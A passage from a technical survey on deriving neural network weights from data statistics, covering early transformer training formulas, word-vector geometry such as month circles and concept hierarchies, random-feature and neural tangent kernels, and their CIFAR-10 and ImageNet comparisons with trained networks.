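| Φ̄: predicted word | "go" earlier | "left" earlier |
|---|---|---|
| go | −4/54 | 4/54 |
| left | 5/54 | −5/54 |
| right | −1/54 | 1/54 |

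The column for "right" is all zeros because nothing comes after it. In the context table, the entry for "right" with "left" earlier is positive, although "right" never directly follows "left" and the pair's entry in the bigram table is negative. In TinyStories, the context table links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

The value matrix combines two of the statistics. In the example, an earlier "go" makes "left" more likely, and "left" comes after "go". So the value matrix turns an attended "go" into a small positive amount of "go" and a negative amount of "left", which the output matrix converts into higher scores for "left" and "right". The attention table Q̄ uses all three statistics. It gives an earlier token a high score if that token helps predict, through the value and output matrices, what usually follows the current token.

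### From five guaranteed steps to 3,200

Im and colleagues proved limits on the error of these formulas, but only for a short time. With L layers and texts of T tokens, the number of steps can be at most

(1/η) × the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L).

The test model had 3 layers and was trained on 200-token texts at a learning rate of 0.005. The theorem holds while the learning rate times the number of steps stays within two limits, 0.044 and 0.028. Dividing the smaller limit by 0.005 gives 5.6, so the theorem covers five steps. At a learning rate of 0.05, it wouldn't cover the first step.

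The guarantee is also loose for the attention matrix. After five steps, the formula multiplies Q̄ by about 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the theorem allows an error of up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. So any evidence that attention follows the formula has to come from experiments.

In the main experiment, the model trained on 65,536 texts from TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. One pass through the stories took 32 steps, so 100 passes took 3,200. Im and colleagues compared trained and computed matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Its square is the share of the trained matrix's squared size that the formula accounts for. They also removed that part from one matrix at a time in a model trained at the larger learning rate, whose loss was otherwise 5.349:

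| Matrix | Lowest cosine similarity, rate 0.005 | Loss without the formula's part, rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9995 | 5.350 to 5.361, depending on the layer |
| Value | 0.9992 | 6.192 to 6.526 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 8.287 |

At the smaller learning rate, the predicted weights almost match the trained ones, apart from overall scale, and the match lasted for 640 times as many steps as the theorem covers. It also held over ten passes with a vocabulary of 10,000 word-pieces. But each step at this rate is small, so the whole run amounts to only about ten passes at the larger rate, measured by steps times learning rate.

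At the larger rate, every matrix still had a similarity of at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. A similarity of 0.7 means that the formula accounts for about half of the matrix. Over those 100 passes, the loss fell from 8.00, which is what uniform guessing among 3,000 words would give (ln 3,000 is 8.006), to 5.35. That final loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 210, which is poor for simple stories, and word frequencies alone might account for much of the improvement. The formulas therefore remain informative well past the range in which they are guaranteed to hold, but the model they describe can't yet write a story.

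In the removal test, the model did worse than uniform guessing without the formula's part of the output matrix. Removing the formula's part from any layer's attention matrix changed the loss by at most 0.012. Attention matches the formula most closely, but at this stage it contributes almost nothing to the model's predictions. The theory predicts this, because attention's leading term has the highest power of η.

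### Pythia-1.4B

Im and colleagues also looked for the same statistics in Pythia-1.4B, which has feed-forward layers, several attention heads per layer and short token vectors. Its matrices have different shapes from the computed ones, so they could not compare the weights directly. Instead, they passed each token through the model on its own and compared the similarities between tokens inside the model with those the formulas predict. They calculated the statistics from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, although Pythia was trained on the Pile.

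Early in training, the token vectors agreed strongly with the formulas in every layer, and so did the attention weights in every layer but the first. The agreement then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Individual attention heads varied more. Those in the second layer took longer to resemble the formula, and those in the thirteenth of the 24 layers were the quickest to diverge from one another. Statistics from a second web collection gave very similar results. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the TinyStories test, because different weights can produce the same similarities between tokens, but they suggest that the early statistics aren't peculiar to the simplified model.

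### Running a model on the computed weights

The obvious next test is to fill a transformer with the computed weights and measure how well it predicts text. Im and colleagues don't report such a test, and nobody else seems to have published one. Removing the formula's part from the trained model shows that the model needs that part, but not how well the part would work alone.

The leading terms alone would probably predict badly. Each row of B̄ is proportional to how common its word is, so the scores after a rare word are all close to zero and the model would guess almost uniformly. In the example, the row for "right" is entirely zero. An ordinary 2-gram table avoids this by dividing each count by the frequency of the preceding word. Since the attention part is also tiny, the leading terms might well predict worse than that table. Im and colleagues note that these features change the model's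 output only slightly, and see them more as a starting point for later learning.

The closest thing to such a test is *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), in which large language models write the weights of question-answering models without gradient descent. One of these models, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, sorts 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts and matches each question and possible answer against a table of 4,288 facts. Claude tests the model on practice questions, looks at the failures and adds a fact or a rule. But the weights aren't computed from the statistics of a text, and the facts come from a language model that was trained by gradient descent.

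### Embeddings and unembeddings

*Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) derives how text statistics shape the embeddings and unembedding vectors of ordinary transformers. Each time a token occurs, gradient descent moves its embedding toward the unembedding vector of the next token, so tokens with similar followers get similar embeddings. A token's unembedding vector likewise moves toward the embeddings of the tokens that came before it. COUNT directly adds much the same mixture of unembedding vectors to its input, and also does this for longer histories.

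Yao and Xu studied the effects of two statistics, which answers occur with a number and which other inputs accompany it, in small networks that added three numbers, two of them between 11 and 20. In ordinary addition, larger numbers lead to larger answers, and the embeddings of 11 to 20 quickly lined up in order of size. Yao and Xu then chose the third number so that all ten had the same range of answers and differed only in which inputs accompanied them. The embeddings still became ordered, but more slowly, as the derivation predicts. When the sums wrap around like hours on a clock, neither statistic distinguishes the ten numbers. In a linear network trained on this version, all ten embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network failed the task. A network with a nonlinear layer succeeded, and its embeddings became ordered through a statistic that involves the answer and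 the other inputs together.

Yao and Xu also trained models on real text from parts of the Pile, using the architecture of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Tokens with similar embeddings tended to be followed by similar sets of tokens, most clearly among the most similar pairs. Their statistics also reproduced groups of similar tokens in the released 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, and the order of its digits from 0 to 9. They warn that this may not work for other released models, because it depends on the starting weights and the actual training data.

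A different statistic may matter at the end of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table that records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. If idealised training continues indefinitely, word and context vectors approach directions closely approximated by the singular value decomposition of the centred table. In a small set of sentences about organisms, the largest component separates plants from animals, and the next mainly separates mammals from other animals. A related calculation with squared loss shows that the model learns larger components first. But the analysis treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, so it doesn't explain how a transformer computes a vector for a context it has never seen.

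### When the readout catches up

In Im and colleagues' formulas, the output matrix changes first. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Pythia models, the readout lags behind the rest of the network several hundred steps into training. After 512 steps, a simple classifier could tell from the features of Pythia-6.9B, almost without error, whether a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet" needed a plural verb, but the model's own readout was still at chance when choosing between "is" and "are". The two results don't conflict, because the formulas cover only the first moments of training, from weights near zero.

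He and colleagues tracked the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary across 32 saved copies of each model. The vectors reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1% of the way through training. At about the same time, they began to reflect word categories, such as animals, from WordNet, a database of how word meanings are related. By step 1,000 of Pythia-160M's training, classifiers could detect all 35 categories tested. When He and colleagues decoded Pythia-1B's features from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000, the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages fell by 1.50, so the features already contained information that the step-256 readout couldn't use.

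The timing also depends on the learning rate. He and colleagues trained small models on the same text, from the same starting weights, and varied only the readout's learning rate. When they quadrupled it, the readout developed earlier, and the early loss was 1.20 lower than in the baseline. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. These were single runs of models with 31 million weights, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The results suggest that no formula using the text alone could give the weights partway through training, although the end result may depend much less on the learning rate.

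### Why months form a circle

Simple text statistics can also explain shapes that persist in fully trained models. In many language models, the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* traces this to how often two months occur near each other, which depends mainly on the number of months between them. January and March, for example, are associated about as strongly as June and August. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same number of months leaves the strength of their association unchanged.

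The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose M\*, the normalised co-occurrence table behind the word vectors, has these entries:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The leading eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.2. Its entries are the same for every season, so it doesn't affect their relative positions. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 0.8. Using these as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.2.

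For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The pair that completes one cycle a year gives the circle, and faster waves with smaller eigenvalues add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open, bent curve. The predicted curves closely match Wikipedia word vectors and a large language model's internal representations. For the US states, where the symmetry is only approximate, the predictions are qualitatively right, with the largest components varying gradually across the map.

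The months still formed a circle in the right order when the vectors were computed without direct information about which months occur together. The researchers blanked every month–month entry in M\* for 25,000 Wikipedia words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. They left out "May", which is also a verb. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would have a similar effect on the table, but would also remove some co-occurrences between months and other words.

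The circle survives the deletion because many other words are also seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Suppose each season in the example has 100 words, and each pair's score depends only on their seasons. All the eigenvalues are then 100 times as large, so those for the circle are 80. Deleting the 16 entries among the four season names subtracts a table whose largest eigenvalue is 2.2, which barely changes the circle. If the vocabulary contained only the season names, the same deletion would leave nothing. In the real data, a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while number words such as "one" and "seven" did not help. Analogies survive deletion for a similar reason.

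Compression also helps fill in the table's blanks. Vectors with too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly keep its broad seasonal pattern and fill in the blanks from it, whereas vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the blanks too. The theory applies to fixed word vectors, but a language model can also use context. If the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from one layer to the next.

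### Concept hierarchies

Categories have a similar explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, May 2026) starts from WordNet's "is a kind of" links, which lead from bird to animal and from animal to organism. On average, M\* falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words.

Suppose "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Each word scores 1 with itself, and the score halves with every link, so "plant" and "animal" score 0.25. Assigning +1 to "plant", "flower" and "tree", −1 to "animal", "bird" and "fish", and 0 to "organism" gives an eigenvector of the score matrix with eigenvalue 1.5. Assigning +1 to "flower", −1 to "tree" and 0 to everything else gives another, with eigenvalue 0.75, and so does the same contrast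 between "bird" and "fish". Apart from a leading eigenvector that has the same sign for every word, the largest component therefore separates plants from animals, and smaller ones make finer distinctions. Nava and Wyart proved that the main splits appear in this coarse-to-fine order in any regular binary tree if the scores are positive and fall with distance.

They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. For both the word vectors and the unembedding vectors in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the main components matched the predictions much better than they did with the words shuffled. The tests excluded words with more than one meaning among the candidates, but real models have to handle such words all the time.

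Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier found that in language models, the difference between a concept's vector and that of its parent, such as "bird" minus "animal", is nearly at right angles to the parent's vector. They argued that this lets a model change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found almost the same right angles in vectors computed only from the fitted curve of score against distance. A model may still use the right angles, but they aren't evidence that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

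## Random features and kernels with a solved readout

The formulas for word vectors and transformers compute a network's internal weights from statistics of its training text. A cruder method leaves the hidden layers at random values and uses the data only to solve for the readout.

Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the targets 1, 0 and 1. The best line through the origin is flat and gets two of the three wrong. Now suppose a network has two hidden nodes with the random weights 0.5 and −2. Both use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first node outputs 0.5 for the input 1 and zero for the others, and the second outputs 2 for the input −1 and zero for the others. Readout weights of 2 and 0.5 fit all three targets exactly. Other random weights would also work, as long as one is positive and one is negative, because the readout can rescale the nodes'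 outputs. Harder tasks need many more random nodes before some combination of them is likely to fit.

Frank Rosenblatt described a network with random hidden weights in 1962, though he trained the readout by correcting its errors instead of solving for its weights. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used random features to make kernel methods, an older family of techniques, practical for large datasets. Around the same time, Guang-Bin Huang promoted networks with a random hidden layer and a least-squares readout as "extreme learning machines". Critics objected that papers from the late 1980s already contained the idea, and Huang replied that there were subtle differences.

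### From random features to kernels

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their features. The Gaussian kernel of width 1, a standard choice, gives two inputs at distance δ the score e^(−δ²/2). Rahimi and Recht approximated it with sine and cosine waves of random frequency. For one-dimensional inputs, they draw a frequency ω from the standard normal distribution and give each input x the features cos(ωx) and sin(ωx). The inner product of the features of x and x′ is cos(ω(x − x′)), and its average over all frequencies is exactly the Gaussian kernel.

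At a distance of 1, the kernel is 0.607. The frequencies 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 give cosines of 0.955, 0.697 and 0.454, which average to an estimate of 0.702. The typical error is about 0.45 divided by the square root of the number of frequencies, or 0.045 with 100 frequencies and 0.0045 with 10,000.

A layer of random ReLU nodes also approaches a kernel as it gets wider. If θ is the angle between two inputs of length 1, the kernel is, up to a constant,

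[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Repeating the formula gives the kernel of a deeper random network. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the other parts of an image network have equally simple counterparts. Convolution adds up the similarities of neighbouring pixels, and average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging nearby positions, averages the similarities. The result is the network's random-feature kernel, which most papers call the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Using it is equivalent to using infinitely many random features without drawing any.

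### Kernel ridge regression and its cost

Ridge regression on the features themselves would require a matrix with one row and one column per feature, which is impossible with infinitely many. But the same prediction can be written using only inner products between examples:

f(x) = k(x)(K + λI)⁻¹Y.

Kernel ridge regression gives each training example a coefficient. To predict the output for a new input x, it multiplies the similarity between x and each example, as measured by the kernel, by that example's coefficient and adds up the results. K contains the kernel values for every pair of training examples, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training example, and Y contains the targets.

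The earlier slope example had inputs 1, 2 and 3, targets 1, 2 and 2, and a ridge solution of 0.733 when λ was 1. If the kernel is the product of two inputs, the formula gives coefficients of 0.267, 0.533 and −0.2 for the three examples. The prediction for x is 0.267x + 0.533 × 2x − 0.2 × 3x, which is again 0.733x.

The drawback is the memory and computation required. With N examples, K has N² entries, and solving the equations exactly takes time proportional to N³. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, K has 2.5 billion entries and fills 20 gigabytes in double precision. Each entry can also be slow to compute, because convolutional kernels with pooling compare every pixel of one image with every pixel of the other. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, estimate that computing K for CIFAR-10 on one graphics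 processor takes less than a minute with the Gaussian kernel and about 300 hours with a good convolutional kernel. The convolutional kernel reduces the error from around 40% to 10%.

Augmentation makes this worse because a kernel method has to treat each altered copy of an image as another example, while a network can train on a new copy in every pass with almost no extra computation. Shankar and colleagues calculate that 100 copies per image would make K 10,000 times larger and might make the equations a million times slower to solve.

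### The neural tangent kernel

The random-feature kernel corresponds to a wide network in which only the readout learns. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced a kernel for wide networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. The derivation starts by approximating the network near its starting weights w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + the sum over all weights of (change in the weight) × (slope of the output).

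Each slope measures how fast the output for x rises as that weight grows, starting from w₀. The approximate output is a weighted sum again, with the slopes as features and the changes as weights, so a squared loss becomes bowl-shaped even for a deep network. The inner product of the slopes for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = the sum over all trained weights of (slope for x) × (slope for x′).

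Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2023) point out in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* that this formula covers both kernels. If only the readout is trained, the slope for each readout weight is the feature it multiplies, so the sum is the random-feature kernel.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, derive what gradient descent with infinitely small steps does to the outputs u on the training examples. With targets y, the outputs change at the rate

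−H(u − y),

where H is the table of tangent kernels between training examples at that moment. This holds for any network, but H normally changes as the weights do. If H stays constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. Training then ends at the kernel regression formula with λ = 0, provided that the outputs start at zero.

A small network shows why H stays nearly constant when there are many nodes. Let it have one input, m hidden nodes and no activation function. Node i multiplies the input by bᵢ, the readout multiplies the result by aᵢ, and the network adds up these products and divides by √m. The tangent kernel is then xx′ times the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ². Start every aᵢ at 1, half of the bᵢ at 1 and the other half at −1, so that the output is zero and the kernel is 2xx′. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1,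 the kernel ends at 2√(1 + 1/m) xx′. The table also includes a version in which all the starting weights are a tenth as large:

| Hidden nodes | Size of starting weights | Largest change in a weight | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 27% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 55% | 41% |

In the second row, thousands of tiny weight changes add up to the required output, so the features barely change. In the third row, the weights start so small that they have to grow substantially, even in a wide network.

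### When a trained network equals its kernel

Arora and colleagues proved that a fully trained ReLU network and the tangent kernel give nearly the same prediction for any given test input, with high probability. The network must be wide enough for the number of training examples, start with outputs close to zero, and train on squared loss with infinitely small steps. In a small demonstration in *Neural Tangents* (2019), the kernel's predictions agreed closely with those of 100 trained networks with 2,048 nodes per hidden layer.

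Ordinary training breaks these conditions. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that a large learning rate or weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can make even wide networks stop behaving like the kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the tangent kernel in effect pulls them toward their random starting values.

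Researchers call training lazy when the hidden layers hardly change, and rich, or feature learning, when they adapt to the task. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) reports that small starting weights usually lead to feature learning, but that training can still be lazy if one layer's weights are much larger than another's. The paper also derives the whole course of training for two-layer linear networks, across the range from lazy to rich. If the inputs are whitened and the starting layers meet a balance condition, the solution needs only the starting weights and the covariance between inputs and targets. The error shrinks exponentially in lazy training, while feature learning produces S-shaped curves like those of the word vectors.

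The theorem describes exactly what some trained networks compute, but those networks aren't typical of the ones people use. Experiments are needed to show whether the kernel performs as well as an ordinary network.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Arora and colleagues made the first such comparison on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with exact tangent kernels for convolutional networks. The kernels and networks had the same architecture and loss, and neither used augmentation or batch normalisation. With global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the readout, the best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy and the best network 83.8%. Later papers cite this gap as 6 to 7 points.

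The gap depended on depth. With three layers, the pooled kernel scored 70.5% and the pooled network 63.8%. Without pooling, the kernel led with up to six layers, but depth helped the networks much more than the kernels, and with 21 layers the network scored 75.6% and the kernel 64.1%.

Later in 2019, Li, Wang and colleagues built augmentation into the kernel in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*. They proved that global average pooling gives the same predictions as adding every shifted copy of every training image, if pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the other. Large shifts produce unrealistic pictures, so they averaged over shifts of only a few pixels, which they called local average pooling. This raised accuracy to 81%. Adding mirror images and a first layer made from patches of the training images raised it to 89%. Li and colleagues noted that this matched AlexNet, the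 network that had made deep learning famous seven years earlier.

The 89% came from a random-feature kernel, not a tangent kernel. Lee and colleagues later found that random-feature kernels usually did better than tangent kernels on images. This is surprising because the tangent kernel corresponds to training every layer, and the random-feature kernel to training only the last. In the lazy regime, training the hidden layers doesn't seem to help much.

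In 2020, Shankar and colleagues started with a simple ten-layer network and built a kernel from the same sequence of operations. With mirror images for both, the kernel reached 89.8% and the network 93.4%. The network rose to 96.0% when they added random crops and blanked out parts of the images, which was too expensive to do for the kernel. By then several pairs of figures could serve as the comparison:

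| CIFAR-10 comparison | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 11 layers, no augmentation | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues, no augmentation | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Shankar and colleagues, mirror images for both | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues, more augmentation for the network | 89.8% | 96.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, crops and mirror images, network with small learning rate | 84.8% | 84.4% |
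| Lee and colleagues, same images, network with large learning rate and weight decay | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The kernels match AlexNet and the network with a small learning rate. The 2020 kernel makes two and a half times as many errors as the best version of its own network. Shankar and colleagues' fairest comparison is probably the one that uses mirror images for both, where the kernel makes about one and a half times as many errors as the network.

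Even that comparison has problems. Lee and colleagues point out that the 89.8% kernel doesn't correspond exactly to any finite network, because it uses a Gaussian formula in place of the one for ReLU. Shankar and colleagues also report choosing one of its settings to maximise test accuracy, though they estimate that this added only about 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer and harder set of 2,000 test images, the kernel scored 78.3% and the network trained with mirror images scored 84.8%, a gap almost twice as wide as on CIFAR-10.

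Comparisons between kernels also depend on how carefully each kernel is tuned. An earlier study found that the tangent kernel beat the Gaussian kernel on 90 small tabular datasets. When Shankar and colleagues tuned both more carefully, the tangent kernel averaged 83.2% and the Gaussian 83.4%.

### What the kernels borrow from trained networks

No one trains a kernel's hidden layers, but people developed its architecture by training networks. In Shankar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the plain Gaussian kernel, which has no convolution or pooling, reached 57.4%. The ten-layer convolutional version reached 88.2% without augmentation, so most of the improvement came from a design borrowed from trained networks. Deeper networks also had better kernels. With five, seven and ten layers, the networks scored 89.8%, 90.2% and 91.2%, and the corresponding ReLU kernels scored 85.8%, 86.6% and 87.5%.

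Kernels, however, depend more on input preprocessing than trained networks do. When Shankar and colleagues replaced whitening with a simpler rescaling of the pixels, the five-layer kernel lost 8 points and the network only 2. A network that learns features can presumably correct for badly scaled inputs in its first layers.

Kernels also can't benefit from every part of the architecture. Lee and colleagues explain that an infinitely wide network without pooling has the same kernel whether positions share filters or each has its own, so sharing has no effect on the network's outputs. They found that only networks far from the lazy regime, such as narrow ones with weight decay, made good use of shared filters. This may partly explain why unpooled networks with the right settings do so much better than their kernels.

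A single network's predictions are also noisier than a kernel's, because they depend partly on the network's random initial weights. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed the gap to their kernel, so those networks had trailed mainly because of this noise. Averaged pooled convolutional networks significantly outperformed the best kernel. Comparing a kernel with one trained network therefore slightly favours the kernel.

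### Kernels on millions of examples

In 2023, Adlam and colleagues spread the work over many machines and raised the limit on kernel regression with these compute-intensive kernels to 5 million examples. At that size, K took about 100 terabytes. They solved the equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of K with a vector and can stop once the remaining error is small. Approximations of K that needed less compute gave clearly worse accuracy.

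They first expanded the CIFAR-10 training set to 20 times its size with altered copies. The convolutional kernel then reached 91.2%, which they believed was the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method. The network with the same ten-layer design was still ahead at 96.0%, so a lack of augmentation explained only part of the gap.

The larger tests used CIFAR-5m, a set of artificial images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The error fell as a power law in the number of examples, over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for the more complex kernels. With 1.6 million of these images, the convolutional kernel scored 89.5% on new images of the same kind, and a standard trained network, ResNet-18, scored 89.4%. Because the architectures differ, the similar scores don't show that feature learning made no difference.

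Fully connected networks give a better idea of how much data a kernel needs to catch up. Their kernel reached 69.9% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test images with 2 million artificial examples, while a trained fully connected network reached 69.4% with the original 50,000 images and augmentation. For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel was still 2 points behind the trained network after 5 million examples. The artificial images probably contain less new information than real photographs would, so these figures may exaggerate the kernels' disadvantage.

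Kernels did relatively better outside standard image tests. On six tasks of predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, Adlam and colleagues beat the best previously reported result on three and fell short on the other three. On a test of the biological activity of small molecules, their kernel had an average precision of 0.265, while comparable trained networks had 0.202 and 0.227 and the best method at the time had 0.301.

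Computing the kernel on full-size photographs is still difficult. ImageNet has fewer examples than CIFAR-5m, but its images are usually 224 pixels wide instead of 32, so comparing two of them takes about 2,400 times as much computation. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, the kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, while published results for networks trained without data augmentation were 43.1% and 45.4%.

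### Predicting a kernel's errors from the data

More recent work has focused on explaining how well kernels perform. The earlier theory could predict the average test error for any number of examples, but it required the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues on the data. Eigenfunctions are to a kernel what eigenvectors are to a matrix, and kernel regression learns those with large eigenvalues from fewer examples. Computing the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues normally involves building and decomposing the huge matrix K.

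Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, some of whom also worked on the word-vector formula, avoid this step. They start from the principal components of the data, and claim that the eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials of those components. These are a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another on normally distributed data. The eigenvalue of each polynomial is approximately

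c × the product of the variances of the components it contains,

where a squared component counts twice, a cubed one three times, and so on. The constant c depends only on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

Suppose the first two components, z₁ and z₂, have variances 4 and 1, and that the kernel is a Gaussian for which c falls by a factor of 20 with each degree. Relative to a constant function, the eigenvalues are:

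| Leading term of the polynomial | z₁ | z₂ | z₁² | z₁z₂ | z₁³ | z₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.0025 |

The kernel learns z₁ first. It needs almost as many examples to learn z₂ as to learn the square of z₁, and it learns the cube of z₁ before the square of z₂. How easily a kernel learns a polynomial therefore depends on the variance of the data as well as the polynomial's degree.

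To predict the error on a real task, Karkada and colleagues also measure how much of each polynomial the labels contain, then put these amounts and the eigenvalues into the existing equations. The predicted learning curves closely followed the measured ones on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. This method predicts how well a kernel will do from a covariance matrix and a polynomial fit to the labels, without computing K.

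The proof of the eigenvalue formula covers only normally distributed data, in the limit where c falls very fast with degree or the Gaussian kernel is very wide. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) independently proved upper and lower bounds that agree with the formula. The formula worked better on complex photographs than on handwritten digits or tabular data, because the components of complex images are closer to a normal distribution.

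The main restriction is that the theory covers only kernels that give the same result when all the inputs are rotated together. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is one such rotation, so these kernels can't use information about which pixels are neighbours. The theory therefore applies to the Gaussian kernel and the kernels of fully connected networks, but not to the convolutional kernels that came closest to trained networks on CIFAR-10.

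*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) extends the theory to the course of training, for kernels whose eigenvalues follow a power law, and *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) extends it to networks that learn features.

Karkada and colleagues also tested feature learning directly. They trained three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single polynomial, and recorded how long each took to reach a low error. The networks learned the polynomials in the order of the kernel's eigenvalues, even though their hidden layers were changing. In lazy training, where the kernel stays fixed, the time is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so the cube of z₁ in the example would take 25 times as long as z₁. But in the feature-learning networks, the time followed 1 divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the cube would take only five times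 as long.

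## Hidden layers computed from the data

Most of the kernels and random-feature networks in the last section have hidden layers that don't depend on the data. But a hidden layer can adapt to the data without gradient descent, and the simplest way is to use patches of the training images as its weights. Adam Coates and colleagues showed in 2011 that one layer of random image patches could reach about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thiry and colleagues later refined this method and tested it on ImageNet.

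### Whitening and image patches

The patches need whitening first, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and this similarity would dominate any comparison between patches. Suppose each patch has just two pixels, measured from their average, and the covariance matrix Σ is the same as the earlier two-word table, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The variance along (1, 1), where both pixels brighten together, is then three times the variance along (1, −1), where one brightens and the other darkens. Whitening multiplies each patch by

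(Σ + λI)^(−1/2).

With λ = 0, whitening divides the (1, 1) part of a patch by √3 and leaves the (1, −1) part unchanged. A uniformly bright patch, (2, 2), shrinks to about (1.15, 1.15), while an edge, (1, −1), stays the same size. Edges therefore count for more in the distance between two whitened patches. A small positive λ keeps the division from magnifying directions that contain little except noise.

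Thiry and colleagues store patches of 6 by 6 pixels, each described by 108 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and the negative of each patch. At every position in a new image, the hidden layer finds the 40% of stored patches nearest to the square there. It outputs 1 for those patches and 0 for the others, then averages the outputs over neighbouring positions.

This is a fairly ordinary hidden layer with an unusual activation function. The squared distance between a square p and a stored patch d is

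|p|² − 2p·d + |d|².

The first term is the same for every stored patch, so ranking the patches requires only a constant and an inner product with d for each one. Each patch supplies the weights of one node, and its squared length supplies the bias.

With 60,000 patches, the network reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the patches with random noise lowered this by 8.1 points, to 78.6%. In a smaller version with 2,048 patches, training the filters end to end changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, so the patches seem to capture features common to photographs more than features specific to the ten classes.

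In the end-to-end experiment, gradient descent found no better filters for this one-layer design. That is weak evidence about deeper networks, whose later filters combine the outputs of earlier ones. Much of the accuracy comes from the architecture and the classifier, since noise filters also do fairly well. When Thiry and colleagues added a trained hidden layer to the classifier, accuracy rose to 88.5%, close to the 89.1% they list for AlexNet and the roughly 90% of the best kernels at the time.

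### The gap on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Thiry and colleagues used only 2,048 patches and shrank the photographs to 64 or 128 pixels across. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy if it has one of the five highest.

| Hidden layers | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolutional network | 18.9% | not reported |
| Fixed wavelets (wave-shaped filters) | 26.1% | 44.7% |
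| Patches, 128-pixel images | 36.0% | 57.6% |
| Patches and one trained layer, 64-pixel images | 39.4% | 62.1% |
| BagNet, 50 trained layers that see small patches | not reported | 70.0% |

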